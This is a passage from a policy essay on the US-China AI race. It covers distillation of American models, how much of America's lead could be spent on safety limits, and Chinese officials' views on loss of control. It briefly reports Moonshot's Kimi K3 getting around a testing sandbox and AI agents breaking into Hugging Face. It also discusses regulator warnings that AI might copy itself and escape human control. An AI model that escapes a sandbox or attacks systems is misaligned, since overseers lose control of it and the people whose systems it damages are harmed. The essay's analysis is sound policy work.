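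In those experiments, DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's outputs. In Epoch's comparison, a student almost as large as R1 scored 72.6 percent on the AIME, a hard mathematics contest, against 79.8 for R1. The smallest student scored 28.9. Distillation cut the compute the students needed severalfold on a test of graduate-level science and at least a hundredfold on an easier mathematics test. The experiments probably overstate what a Chinese lab gains from Claude, because R1's reasoning was fully visible, whereas Claude's is mostly hidden.

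At the institute's rate of 3.25 months per doubling, 6.5 months is two doublings, so distillation is equivalent to having four times as much compute. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several without closing it, which is about the same. But both estimates rely on the R1 experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

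The compute ratio matters just as much. Chinese models are about seven months behind, so if the American compute advantage should produce a longer lead, fast following has recovered the difference. A ratio of 16 to 1 should produce a lead of 13 months, so China recovers six months, or nearly half. The 9 to 1 national ratio should produce a lead of 10.3 months, of which China recovers about a third. But Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has only 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, which should produce a lead of about six months and leave nothing for fast following to explain. If Parrack's ratio is right, either fast following matters much less than the institute thinks or compute matters more.

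People who train models are often sceptical about distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by someone at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The writer thinks that if American models became unavailable, Chinese labs could pay experts in China to produce the data, though this would be slower and more expensive. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* grants that distillation can help a lab catch up much faster, but calls the impact of the three campaigns Anthropic described in February "very mixed". Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* calls for sanctions on the labs involved, but it also accepts that the size of the effect is unclear, partly because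 training on another model's outputs doesn't always improve a model.

China could probably replace much of the data eventually, as the Zyphra writer argues. But CNAS says that China's industry for expert data and practice environments is underdeveloped, and for a limit lasting a year or so, the present market matters more than the one China could build. Distillation and reinforcement learning also overlap more than the Zyphra writer suggests. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for its reinforcement learning, and labs can also use Claude to write the practice tasks.

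### From dependence to delay

Suppose compute alone would put China 13 months behind and fast following recovers half of that, leaving a gap of 6.5 months. Now suppose a limit delays American labs by two months. The distance that compute alone would leave falls to 11 months, and half of it is 5.5. China therefore gets one month less help than before and ends up one month behind its old schedule. In general:

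**delay caused in China = share of the distance recovered × delay imposed on American developers**

If half of Chinese progress depends on American progress, China loses half a month for every month America loses. If the share is one third, it loses ten days.

This assumes that the help shrinks steadily as the gap closes. But fast following might instead cut the compute Chinese labs need by a fixed factor of four for as long as American models are better. Chinese labs would then keep closing the gap during a short American delay, and would slow only once they had caught up with the models they were learning from. MiniMax's haste to switch models is evidence against this, since it suggests that a newer model is much more useful than an old one. Still, the possibility of a fixed reduction is a reason to use a lower value for short limits.

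An American slowdown also can't take back what Chinese labs have already collected, and labs that are seven months behind can still learn plenty from the models already on sale. The effect on China would therefore be small at first and grow as those models became outdated.

### What could weaken the effect

Measures against distillation may already have made China less dependent on American progress. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. ChinaTalk cites early evidence from Anthropic that distillers now collect 90 to 99 percent less data as a result. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

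Even a 99 percent cut might leave enough tokens to distil a model. One percent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is about 1.5 million, or 14 billion to 38 billion tokens at Lambert's rate, and Epoch estimates that distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion. The remaining tokens would be less useful without the reasoning, but researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

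Labs also can't easily hide what an agent does. When a developer uses Claude to write software, the commands it gives to edit files and run tests usually appear on the developer's machine. A Chinese lab can collect those actions, check the code by running it, and do its own reinforcement learning from there. ChinaTalk thinks China has copied most in agentic coding and is closest to the United States there. Agentic coding is also the skill a model most needs to help build its successor.

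The trade in resold access will probably survive the new measures too. Lawfare reports that professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China pay for it, as well as AI companies, so the sellers would have customers even if every Chinese lab stopped distilling. The middlemen forge identity documents and, if that fails, travel to low-income countries to recruit real people who can pass the identity checks in person.

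These measures are easy to count twice. If they work, the American lead grows, but China then depends less on American models, so an American slowdown delays it less. Someone who expects distillation to end soon can hope for a longer lead, but can't also expect an American slowdown to delay China by depriving it of models to distil.

Chinese labs also make their own discoveries. Epoch credits DeepSeek with MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Anthropic names talent, along with chip loopholes and distillation, as a reason that Chinese models are close behind. eWeek quotes a leading figure in Chinese AI who thinks his country's researchers are experts at "optimising within existing frameworks" but lack the "risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm". If he is right, an American slowdown would hurt China much more by delaying new kinds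 of methods than by delaying larger versions of existing ones.

Beijing might also respond to an American slowdown by spending more on independent research. Limit C would halve American research compute and delay American labs by about 3.25 months. Under that limit, if fast following recovers a third of the distance, Chinese labs would need about 40 percent more compute to cancel their own delay. If it recovers half, they would need to double their compute. That much would be hard to buy with money alone during a chip shortage. Imports of H200s could supply it if Nvidia resumed shipments and Beijing let them in. But Beijing could allow the imports, or increase its funding, without any American slowdown, so only the extra effort that a limit provokes should count against the limit. Epoch already saw signs in China's latest five-year plan that the country was moving towards building artificial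 general intelligence.

### Values to use for the delay in China

| | Months China loses for each month American labs lose | Under limit C (3.25 months) | Under a one-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.3 months | 1.2 months |
| Central | 0.3 | 1 month | 3.6 months |
| High | 0.6 | 2 months | 7.2 months |

These values are judgements. The central value is slightly below the one-third implied by the 9 to 1 ratio, to allow for measures against distillation and for the models already on sale. The high value is the institute's estimate of one half plus an allowance for copied methods and cheaper training materials, which that estimate leaves out. The low value suits a limit lasting a few months, or a case where the new measures have stopped most distillation.

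The value could be zero if Parrack's compute ratio is right, or if fast following works like a fixed discount and the limit is short. It would be negative only if Beijing responded strongly enough to outweigh everything China lost by having less to copy. A value of 1 would mean that Chinese progress would stop if American progress did, which is one way to read the agencies' word "core". That seems unlikely, because Chinese labs train their own large models and publish methods that American labs use.

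For limit A, which delays American labs by a day and a half, the central value gives about half a day. For limit B, the six-month release hold, the formula gives almost nothing because American research continues. That is misleading, since the hold would deprive Chinese labs of new models to learn from.

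## Working out how much of the lead could be spent on safety

In his 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined an American lead of two years and suggested using six months of it to make American systems safe, which would still leave America eighteen months ahead. By September 2026, as Bauschard reports it, he was saying that democracies can slow only by the size of their lead, because if they slow by more, Chinese projects could pull ahead.

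A country that used the maximum allowed by the 2026 rule would end up level with its rival, a position Amodei described in 2025 as a dilemma with no good options. His earlier example is more cautious because it uses only a quarter of the lead, which would be less than two months of today's seven.

Both amounts are small next to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. With a seven-month lead, America could take an extra year without falling behind only if China also lost time, voluntarily or not, or if America widened the lead first. Amodei is counting on export controls to widen it and would like an agreement with Beijing. Anthropic estimates that tighter controls and an end to distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would cover the year, but America doesn't have that lead yet.

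### The four limits in months

Limit C, which halves research compute, sets America back about 3.25 months. If America starts with a seven-month lead and the limit has no effect on China, about 3.75 months of the lead remain. If China loses 0.3 months for every month America loses, 4.7 months remain.

The table applies the same formula to all four limits. The low column assumes a four-month lead and a loss in China of 0.1 months for each month lost in the United States. The central column uses seven months and 0.3, and the high column uses nine months and 0.6. A negative number means that China is ahead.

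| Remaining lead, in months | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| A: testing and disclosure | 4.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| B: six-month release hold, internal models | 4 to 4.6 | 7 to 8.8 | 9 to 12.6 |
| B: six-month release hold, public models | −2 to −1.4 | 0 to 1.8 | 1 to 4.6 |
| C: research compute halved for a year | 1.1 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| D: halt, after six months | −1.4 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

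Limit A uses up about a day of the lead. Limit C keeps America ahead in every column, but in the low column the lead shrinks to one month, which is no bigger than the likely error in measuring it. In the central column, Limit C uses up about a third of the lead, a little more than the quarter in Amodei's example.

The result for C also depends on how many months of lead a doubling of compute provides. At the top rate of 7.2 months, C would leave the United States two months ahead in the central column and put China two and a half months ahead in the low one. The low case is hard to believe, because if compute mattered that much, a lab with 3.5 times as much of it should be about 13 months ahead. A lead of only four months would mean that Chinese labs make up most of the difference by copying. An American delay should then slow them by far more than a tenth of a month for each month it lasts,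 unless copying reduces the compute they need by a fixed proportion.

The longer a cap lasts, the more of the lead it uses up. At Parrack's rate, American labs would lose 3.6 months a year, but China would also be delayed, so the lead would shrink by about 2.5 months a year. A seven-month lead would last a little under three years.

ChinaTalk similarly expects limits on compute or on the use of AI in research to use up "a chunk" of the lead, but probably not all of it.

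### Release holds and the two leads

Holding back a release shortens the public lead but not the internal one, which may even grow because Chinese labs have only older models to learn from.

On ChinaTalk's own estimates, a six-month hold would add three months to the internal lead. Without a hold, China recovers half of a 13-month gap and ends up 6.5 months behind. With the hold, the best public model is six months behind the best internal one, so China is only seven months behind the public model it learns from and recovers 3.5 months. That leaves it 9.5 months behind the best internal model. The smaller gains in the table come from the same calculation with the central value of 0.3 instead of 0.5.

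ChinaTalk's opening example is more optimistic. It suggests that if copying is worth six months to China, a six-month hold may hardly change the balance of who has the best models, because China would lose about six months of new models to copy. But if distillation recovers half the distance, as ChinaTalk estimates, China would lose only about three months of progress, and the public lead would shrink by the other three.

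The lower end of each range for B assumes that the hold has no effect on China. The upper end is probably too high, because a hold doesn't stop Chinese labs from copying methods, hiring researchers or stealing weights. The public figures start from leads of 4, 6 and 7 months, because the central and high values of the lead include an allowance for unreleased models.

A hold therefore uses up little of the lead that matters most for military power, but it also gives little protection against accidents inside the labs.

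### How long the lead would last in a halt

If the United States halted indefinitely, its lead would run out after L ÷ (1 − d) months, where L is the lead in months and d is how many months China is delayed by each month of the halt. With a seven-month lead and a delay of 0.3, that is 7 ÷ 0.7, or ten months.

| Lead when the halt starts | China loses nothing | 0.1 per month | 0.3 per month | 0.6 per month |
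|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 7 months | 7 | 7.8 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 9 months | 9 | 10 | 12.9 | 22.5 |

Each figure is also the time China would need to reach today's American frontier with no new American work to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that this would take 13 to 14 months, or up to 16 if it allows for unreleased models, so 17.5 and 22.5 months are too long. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a compatible estimate from Saif Khan that the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan also works with the Institute for Progress, the source of ChinaTalk's figure, so his estimate adds little support.

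Catching up is easier than moving ahead. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. One Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass the original. If he is right, Chinese labs would slow down once they caught up with American labs that had halted development, but they would not stop. A ban like ByteDance's should make a lab better at advancing without a leader to copy, and a long American halt would give other labs time to learn to do the same.

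### Slowing to China's speed

Parrack argues that America has room to pace its AI development because its main advantage is a compute lead of several years, which matters more than a research lead of a few months. He estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives only about 1.9 times the research speed, because research doesn't divide neatly into parallel tasks. This implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute.

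A leading American lab could therefore match a Chinese lab's speed with 29 percent of its compute (1 ÷ 3.5). If it used twice the Chinese lab's compute, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and have more than 40 percent of its chips left for safety, security and customers. Under limit C it would work about 1.3 times as fast.

Matching China's research compute would also leave America most of its chips for running AI workers. If China put half its compute into research and America matched that amount, America would have about 17 times as much left as China for everything else (8.5 against 0.5, where China's total compute is 1). If four American labs each matched China's research separately, the ratio would still be 14 to 1.

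The claim about research speed is harder to reconcile with the record. American labs that worked almost twice as fast as their Chinese rivals should have steadily widened their lead, yet it has averaged about seven months, presumably because the Chinese labs copy from them. If an American lab slowed to its Chinese rival's research speed, the rival would still be copying from it, and the lead would shrink until there was little left to copy. Parrack's argument therefore gives good reason to think that America wouldn't fall far behind, but weaker reason to think that it would keep a seven-month lead.

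He raises another objection himself, that China might pool its compute while American companies couldn't. On the AI Futures Project's older figures, the American leader would have at most twice the compute of a pooled Chinese project, and limit C would make them equal. With the newer national ratio of nine to one and the same degree of pooling, the leader would have about three times as much, and limit C would reduce that to one and a half times.

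Pacing uses up some of the lead, but it could also help protect the rest by giving labs time to improve their security. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the models or methods behind it, and cites a 2024 RAND finding that the labs were not on track to secure themselves against a state. But supporters of a particular limit can count better security as a benefit only if they have some reason to think the labs would use the time for it.

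### Proposals from the AI Futures Project and Anton Leicht

The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and policy plans for very advanced AI, wants far more delay than the current lead could cover. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose starting with domestic rules and then trying to extend them into an international agreement, arguing in part that domestic rules would also slow China.

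Larsen and Dean's cap, which would limit capabilities research to 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027, would use up most of the lead or more than all of it. If it delayed American labs by seven months, as the formula gives, the central estimate of the remaining lead would be about two months. If it delayed them by a year, as Larsen and Dean estimate, China would be about 1.4 months ahead. Their example company also cuts its research compute more than fourfold. After a cut that size, a lab that started with 3.5 times as much research compute as its Chinese rival would have about 0.8 times as much, assuming the Chinese lab also spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities.

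Larsen and Dean say that a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover and that governments should use the year to set up something more durable.

The cap would also need inspection to work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a developer could evade almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Evasion would preserve some of the lead, but the limit would no longer provide the safety it was meant to provide.

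After Amodei's November essay, Lifland (2026) explained the disagreement in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowing, and America's lead is far shorter than that. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China was determined to race, he thinks America should resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

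On the central estimates, the proposed pause could last about ten months before China caught up, or less if America wanted to still be ahead when it resumed. Lifland and Amodei both accept that the lead limits what America can do alone. Lifland would use it to get a deal, whereas Amodei seems to hope that a slower domestic pace will reduce most of the risk.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, objects to pauses but not to slowing. He thinks halting and then resuming from a worse position is a blunder. He describes pacing as going faster when security and resilience are good and slower when more speed would overwhelm institutions. That is a sensible way to spend a limited lead, because it saves the months of lead for when they are most useful. But it requires someone to judge correctly when to slow, and Leicht admits that nobody yet knows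 how pacing would work in practice. He worries that if nobody develops a good mechanism now, policymakers will adopt a bad one later.

### When AI does the research

The calculations so far count every month of lead as equal. If AI systems start doing most of the research on their successors, a month of lead could contain much more progress than it does now.

Fist and colleagues say AI capabilities double about every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. A seven-month lead in software development is therefore one doubling. If self-improvement cut the doubling time to two months, the same lead would be 3.5 doublings, or about an elevenfold gap. At the 25-fold speed-up in the AI Futures Project's model, seven months would contain almost 15 years of progress at the earlier pace.

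Suppose American labs reach a point at which AI makes research five times as fast (an invented figure), and Chinese labs reach it seven months later. By then the American labs have made progress that would have taken 35 months at the old speed. If they had already spent six months of their lead on safety, they would have made only five months' worth. Those six months would therefore reduce the American lead by thirty months of progress, when the gap might matter most.

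This makes the lead more valuable both to people who want to win and to people who want to be careful. Aschenbrenner has this period in mind when he argues, in the "The Free World Must Prevail" section of *Situational Awareness*, that a lead matters for safety too. If America still had a lead then, it could stop for a few months without being overtaken, and researchers would be studying the systems that worried them instead of weaker ones.

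Saving the lead for later has its own risks. If progress becomes very fast, a lab might pass the dangerous point within weeks, before anyone agreed that it was time to stop. Theft might erase the lead before it is used, and any months that America never uses for caution don't make anything safer. Some work also has to come early, because auditors need time to learn how to check a lab's compute and labs need time to secure their weights.

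The proposals differ mainly in when they would spend the lead. Lifland would start immediately. Fist and colleagues would wait until automated research reached a threshold of severe risk, and would try to extend the lead over China in the meantime. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan stress that slowing down would do harm, such as delaying cures for diseases, and that the danger remains uncertain. Waiting makes sense if somebody can recognise the threshold in time. Amodei believes that self-improvement has sped up progress since the summer, and if he is right, there may not be many months left to wait.

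Amodei's proposed speed limits on full recursive self-improvement are meant to keep any month from becoming so valuable. They would work until Chinese labs could reach the same point. On the central figures, that would be about ten months after American labs stopped there. A longer limit would need a wider lead or China's agreement.

Self-improvement might also widen the American lead without any policy. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a country with more compute could run more of them, and Parrack expects the compute advantage to increasingly translate into faster progress. If so, a lead of only a few months could be enough when America reaches that stage, provided its labs could then use their chips. A cap like limit C, if still in force, would take away much of that advantage, so a cap's end date could matter more than its size.

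### Objections to spending any of it

Some critics would spend none of the lead. Leavy calls slowing down "an act of painful self-sabotage". He thinks China already leads in open-weight models and is gaining leverage as developing countries adopt them, so America has no open-weight lead to spend. The example with the invented fivefold speed-up supports him if the race to superintelligence is close and self-improvement is about to begin, because a few months lost now could then become a very large gap.

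But the plan he objects to includes only one unilateral commitment so far, which is to let evaluators into one company's labs. Nothing in the table suggests that this would lose America the lead. His argument is much stronger against Larsen and Dean's cap or a long halt. It is weakest against a release hold, which lets American research continue, unless he means the race for users. In that race, delaying the release of an open model would give Chinese models more time to spread.

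Someone who refuses to use even a month of the lead for safety must also explain why being first makes America safer than being level. Being first could decide who controls the technology, which is what Trump and Bessent care about. But if American labs take the same risks with a seven-month lead as they would with none, the lead doesn't help prevent an accident in their own systems.

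## Judging what China would do: its aims and its own caution

The calculations so far assume that China loses time only because its labs have less to copy. Beijing could also deliberately slow its labs down, or respond to American restraint by speeding them up. Judging which is more likely requires inferring the intentions of a secretive government, and people on both sides of the debate tend to quote the official statements that support their view.

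Evidence of China's intentions is stronger when more would have to be given up to produce it insincerely. A newspaper column is weak evidence because publishing one requires almost no sacrifice. A leader's speech is a little stronger, because officials treat it as guidance. Plans and budgets are stronger still because they move money, and so are binding rules, at least if somebody enforces them, because they stop companies from doing things they want to do. The strongest evidence is a decision that gave up time, money or advantage for the sake of caution.

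### Columns, speeches and plans

In 2026, Chinese state media published both warnings about superintelligence and suspicion of American motives for slowing AI. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), a February interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was subtitled "Better slow than sorry". Zeng said that people might struggle to control a superintelligence because they might not understand its thoughts. *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence* (2026), in the Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, is a January dialogue between Zeng and the same interviewer. By September, the Global Times was quoting experts who saw American talk of slowing as a move against China. Someone who read only one of these newspapers could therefore be misled about the range of views in China's state media.

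*Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, deserves more weight because it explains Party doctrine. In mid-November it warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The article did not call for slowing down, and it may express only the journal's own view.

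The Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials, said in April 2023 that China should value the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and guard against its risks. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China could act on all of these statements while developing AI at almost any speed.

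Guidelines from the Party and the cabinet on 9 October 2026 called again for Xi's three systems, according to Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*. The repetition suggests a lasting concern but slow progress, since Xi had asked for the systems eighteen months earlier. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* adds that the guidelines leave agencies to work out the standards and enforcement.

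Most of China's AI planning is about using the technology. The AI Plus programme, which the cabinet launched in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy, aims for more than 70 percent uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A country could meet these adoption targets with models well behind the frontier. The October guidelines promise to carry out AI Plus in full, including connected cars, AI phones and humanoid robots. They also warn officials against "swarm-like" rushes into high technology and threaten to hold them accountable for large losses from blind investment, which a government preparing an all-out sprint would probably not do.

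But the same guidelines call for breakthroughs in AI theory and more computing power. They also invoke the "new nationwide system", Beijing's method of concentrating state resources on a few priority technologies, which it would presumably use for a national AI project if it wanted one. The state has also spent heavily on chips. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Chips are useful for factories, weapons and superintelligence, so this spending doesn't show which of them Beijing wants most.

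### Rules, and why censorship isn't safety

China's cyberspace regulator has written about losing control of AI since 2024, and its warnings have become more definite. The Straits Times describes the first three documents below, and The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) describes the last.

| Date | Document | What it added on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI safety framework | Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with people for control |
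| September 2025 | Expanded framework | A sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour; users keep the final decision |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | AI has shown a self-accelerating trend that could exceed human control |

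In two years, the regulator went from describing a scenario it could not rule out to describing a trend it thinks has begun. According to an expert commentary on its website, the 2025 principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. But the framework is only advisory, and nothing described in these accounts would stop a training run. China's standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments but apparently don't require them.

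The binding rules on companies mostly address other matters. VOA lists measures on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services, under which providers may have to pass security assessments, register their algorithms and control prohibited content. "Safety" in these rules includes keeping out politically sensitive material. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, used the word just as broadly in September. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that he listed six principal risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime.

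People who cite China's strict AI regulation as proof that it takes catastrophic risk seriously are therefore often citing censorship. Graylin comes close to this in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* when he calls China's AI industry one of the most heavily regulated in the world and notes that the government reviews models before release. A good test is whether a rule would apply to a model the public never uses. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt developers who don't offer a service to the public, so they would not have applied to an accident during testing like the one at Hugging Face.

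The censorship system could still matter later, because it gives Beijing a register of developers, a review before release and experience in imposing nationwide requirements quickly. If Chinese leaders decided that loss of control was urgent, they could require tests for it much faster than Congress could.

### What the labs do

Chinese labs have published some warnings of their own. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy", according to the Korea Times. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul in May 2024, which ask companies to publish how they would handle severe risks, though a signature is weaker evidence of caution than test results would be.

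In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing, in a test run by outsiders. The Straits Times attributes the sandbox to Britain's AI Security Institute, and the Korea Times credits the finding to an American firm, Frontier Security. The incident shows that Chinese models can misbehave in the same way as American ones, but it is weak evidence of how careful Moonshot is. Moonshot's decision to publish the weights, which it can't take back, is better evidence of that.

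No Chinese lab is widely known to have paused a training run, as OpenAI did in August, or to have withheld a strong model from the public because of its dangers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Chinese labs may be less cautious. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested another explanation, that Chinese AI might not be advanced enough to pose the risks Americans were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks. If the US lead is seven months, the central estimate, then by about February 2027 Chinese labs should have agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face, and what the labs do then will help test his explanation.

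In one case, Beijing held up imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, which slowed its labs. Graylin counts this as China slowing its own AI development, but Beijing's motive was self-reliance, so the decision isn't evidence of caution. It is good evidence that Beijing won't sacrifice everything to reach superintelligence in the next year or two, although a government expecting a ten-year race might make the same choice.

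### Whether Beijing wants superintelligence

The usual argument that China is not racing to build superintelligence rests on plans like AI Plus. Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, thinks America is racing towards AGI while China competes to spread "good enough" AI as widely as possible. The introduction to *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the Chinese scholar Di, similarly describes a leadership that favours adopting AI for specific uses. Mateusz came to the same view in early 2025. He also cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who pointed out that the commission recommending an American Manhattan Project for AGI gave no evidence that Beijing was seeking AGI for a decisive advantage. If this reading is right, China may be content to follow at a distance, since following costs little.

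But Chinese companies openly state bigger ambitions. DeepSeek says its mission is to unravel "the mystery of AGI". CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) summarises an NBC report on Alibaba embracing both AGI and superintelligence. According to jacquesthibs, by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AI that matches people but not yet in AI far beyond them. That would explain why they are both ambitious and fairly relaxed.

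Chinese companies' aims matter more for the remaining lead than the Chinese leadership's preferences do. China can keep advancing even if Beijing doesn't want superintelligence, so long as it lets companies pursue it. Graylin's own evidence supports this. He says neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before January 2025, and he explains the rapid release of open models as business strategy: Alibaba wanted cloud customers, DeepSeek wanted researchers and MiniMax wanted developers. He presents this to show that there is no unified state threat, but it also means that the labs would probably keep going at full speed during an American slowdown unless Beijing stopped them.

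China's military is interested in AI, but its interest looks much like the rest of the country's applications agenda. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and found military researchers distilling Western models to make smaller, specialised tools, including one for summarising code. Most of that work used models from 2023 and 2024, so it shows the minimum the military can do now. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* claims that China's leading developers have little or no link to the military and focus on civilian uses. Both can be true, since an army can adapt a civilian model, especially an open one, without its developer's help. An analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says the military wants AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. None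 of this needs superintelligence, though if China led in AI, it would clearly put its models to military as well as industrial use.

Official silence about superintelligence doesn't show that China lacks interest in it, or that it has a secret project. The Politburo named AGI in 2023, long before most of Washington did, and an interested government might keep quiet to avoid alarming its rival. A national project would need to pool chips that China has in short supply, and would probably show up in chip allocations, power contracts and the movement of well-known researchers. The absence of those signs would be better evidence that there is no such project than official silence is.

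### How China answered the American debate

Chinese commentators were arguing against a slowdown before September. In June, Anthropic published a report on self-improving AI that called for the leading labs to slow or pause together. In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai points out that Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing three days before the report and released a stronger model five days after it. The center also doubts that anyone could verify a pause, and cites the Pentagon's agreement in May to put AI from eight American firms on its classified networks as a sign that American research is moving out of sight.

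After Amodei's essay, the accusation became one of containment. Qi quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who predicted that "no company will actually slow down" and thought each one wanted its rivals to slow down while it carried on. This is the China objection in reverse, and Ma offers no more evidence for it than Bessent did for his version. The Foreign Ministry's spokesman said fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global AI governance.

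The charge is partly fair. Amodei did combine his call for slower development with stronger chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. To Beijing, the package looks like a request to accept permanent second place in exchange for safety. But Ma is wrong that nobody would slow down, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training even though it hurt them.

Chinese officials acknowledged the dangers but tended to locate them in American AI. On 13 September, the day before the Foreign Ministry's remarks, Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models such as Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. In *Who Takes the Blame for AI Possibly Losing Control?*, published on *Qiushi*'s website in July, Zhong Yan (2026) accepts that loss of control is a real risk and cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of what light American regulation leads to, but opposes refusing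 to develop AI. Fear of this kind can lead to stronger defences and more capable Chinese models as easily as to restraint.

Some Chinese experts worry about the technology itself, whoever builds it. In July, Zeng Yi told a forum in Beijing that AI might replace people and cause their extinction, and that people must not forget their duty to control it, according to the Chinese news report *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (观察者网, 2026). The concern predates Anthropic's campaign. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that the computer scientist Huang Tiejun and six colleagues published a paper in 2021 on countermeasures to the security risks of AGI. These experts can get their views into official newspapers, but there is little public evidence that they can delay a model.

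### What would change Beijing's course

Critics of racing most fear an American national project to build superintelligence. They argue that it would make China start racing, which they say Americans wrongly accuse it of doing already. Mateusz compares such a project to the Manhattan Project, which he says caused the Soviet Union to build its own bomb. But Stalin had a small programme by 1943 and turned it into an emergency effort after Hiroshima. By that precedent, an American project would speed up Chinese work that already exists.

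The Cairo Review essay raises a more dangerous possibility. If Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI using chips made in Taiwan, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have. The essay also suggests that officials in Beijing know the American theory of a decisive advantage but have probably not thought it through.

The provocation claim has had a weak test. Washington has talked about winning the race and restricted chips for years, and Beijing has responded mainly with chip funds and AI Plus, without a visible crash programme for AGI. Talk and export controls therefore don't seem to be enough to provoke one, though a declared government project might be. In any case, the claim is an argument against starting such a project. It doesn't show that a reporting law or a cap on research would calm anyone in Beijing, so someone can consistently oppose both the project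 and the law.

A serious accident might change more, depending on whose it was. The attack on Hugging Face was American, and Chinese commentators could treat it as an American failure. If an agent from a Chinese lab damaged a Chinese bank or hospital, it would be harder to blame Washington. Even then, Beijing might respond by tightening control over who may use agents, which is easier for it than slowing research.

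American restraint might also strengthen cautious officials in Beijing, by giving them an answer to colleagues who say America will never slow down. The tone softened during the autumn. In late September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. *Qiushi*'s warning about human survival followed in November, and after meeting Xi that month, Trump said they had agreed to "joint guardrails". But China's record of the meeting gives little more detail, and no written statement includes the understanding Bessent described, that people should stay involved in military decisions. Diplomacy before a summit explains the change at least as well as American restraint does, since the only restraint by then was a few companies' temporary pauses.

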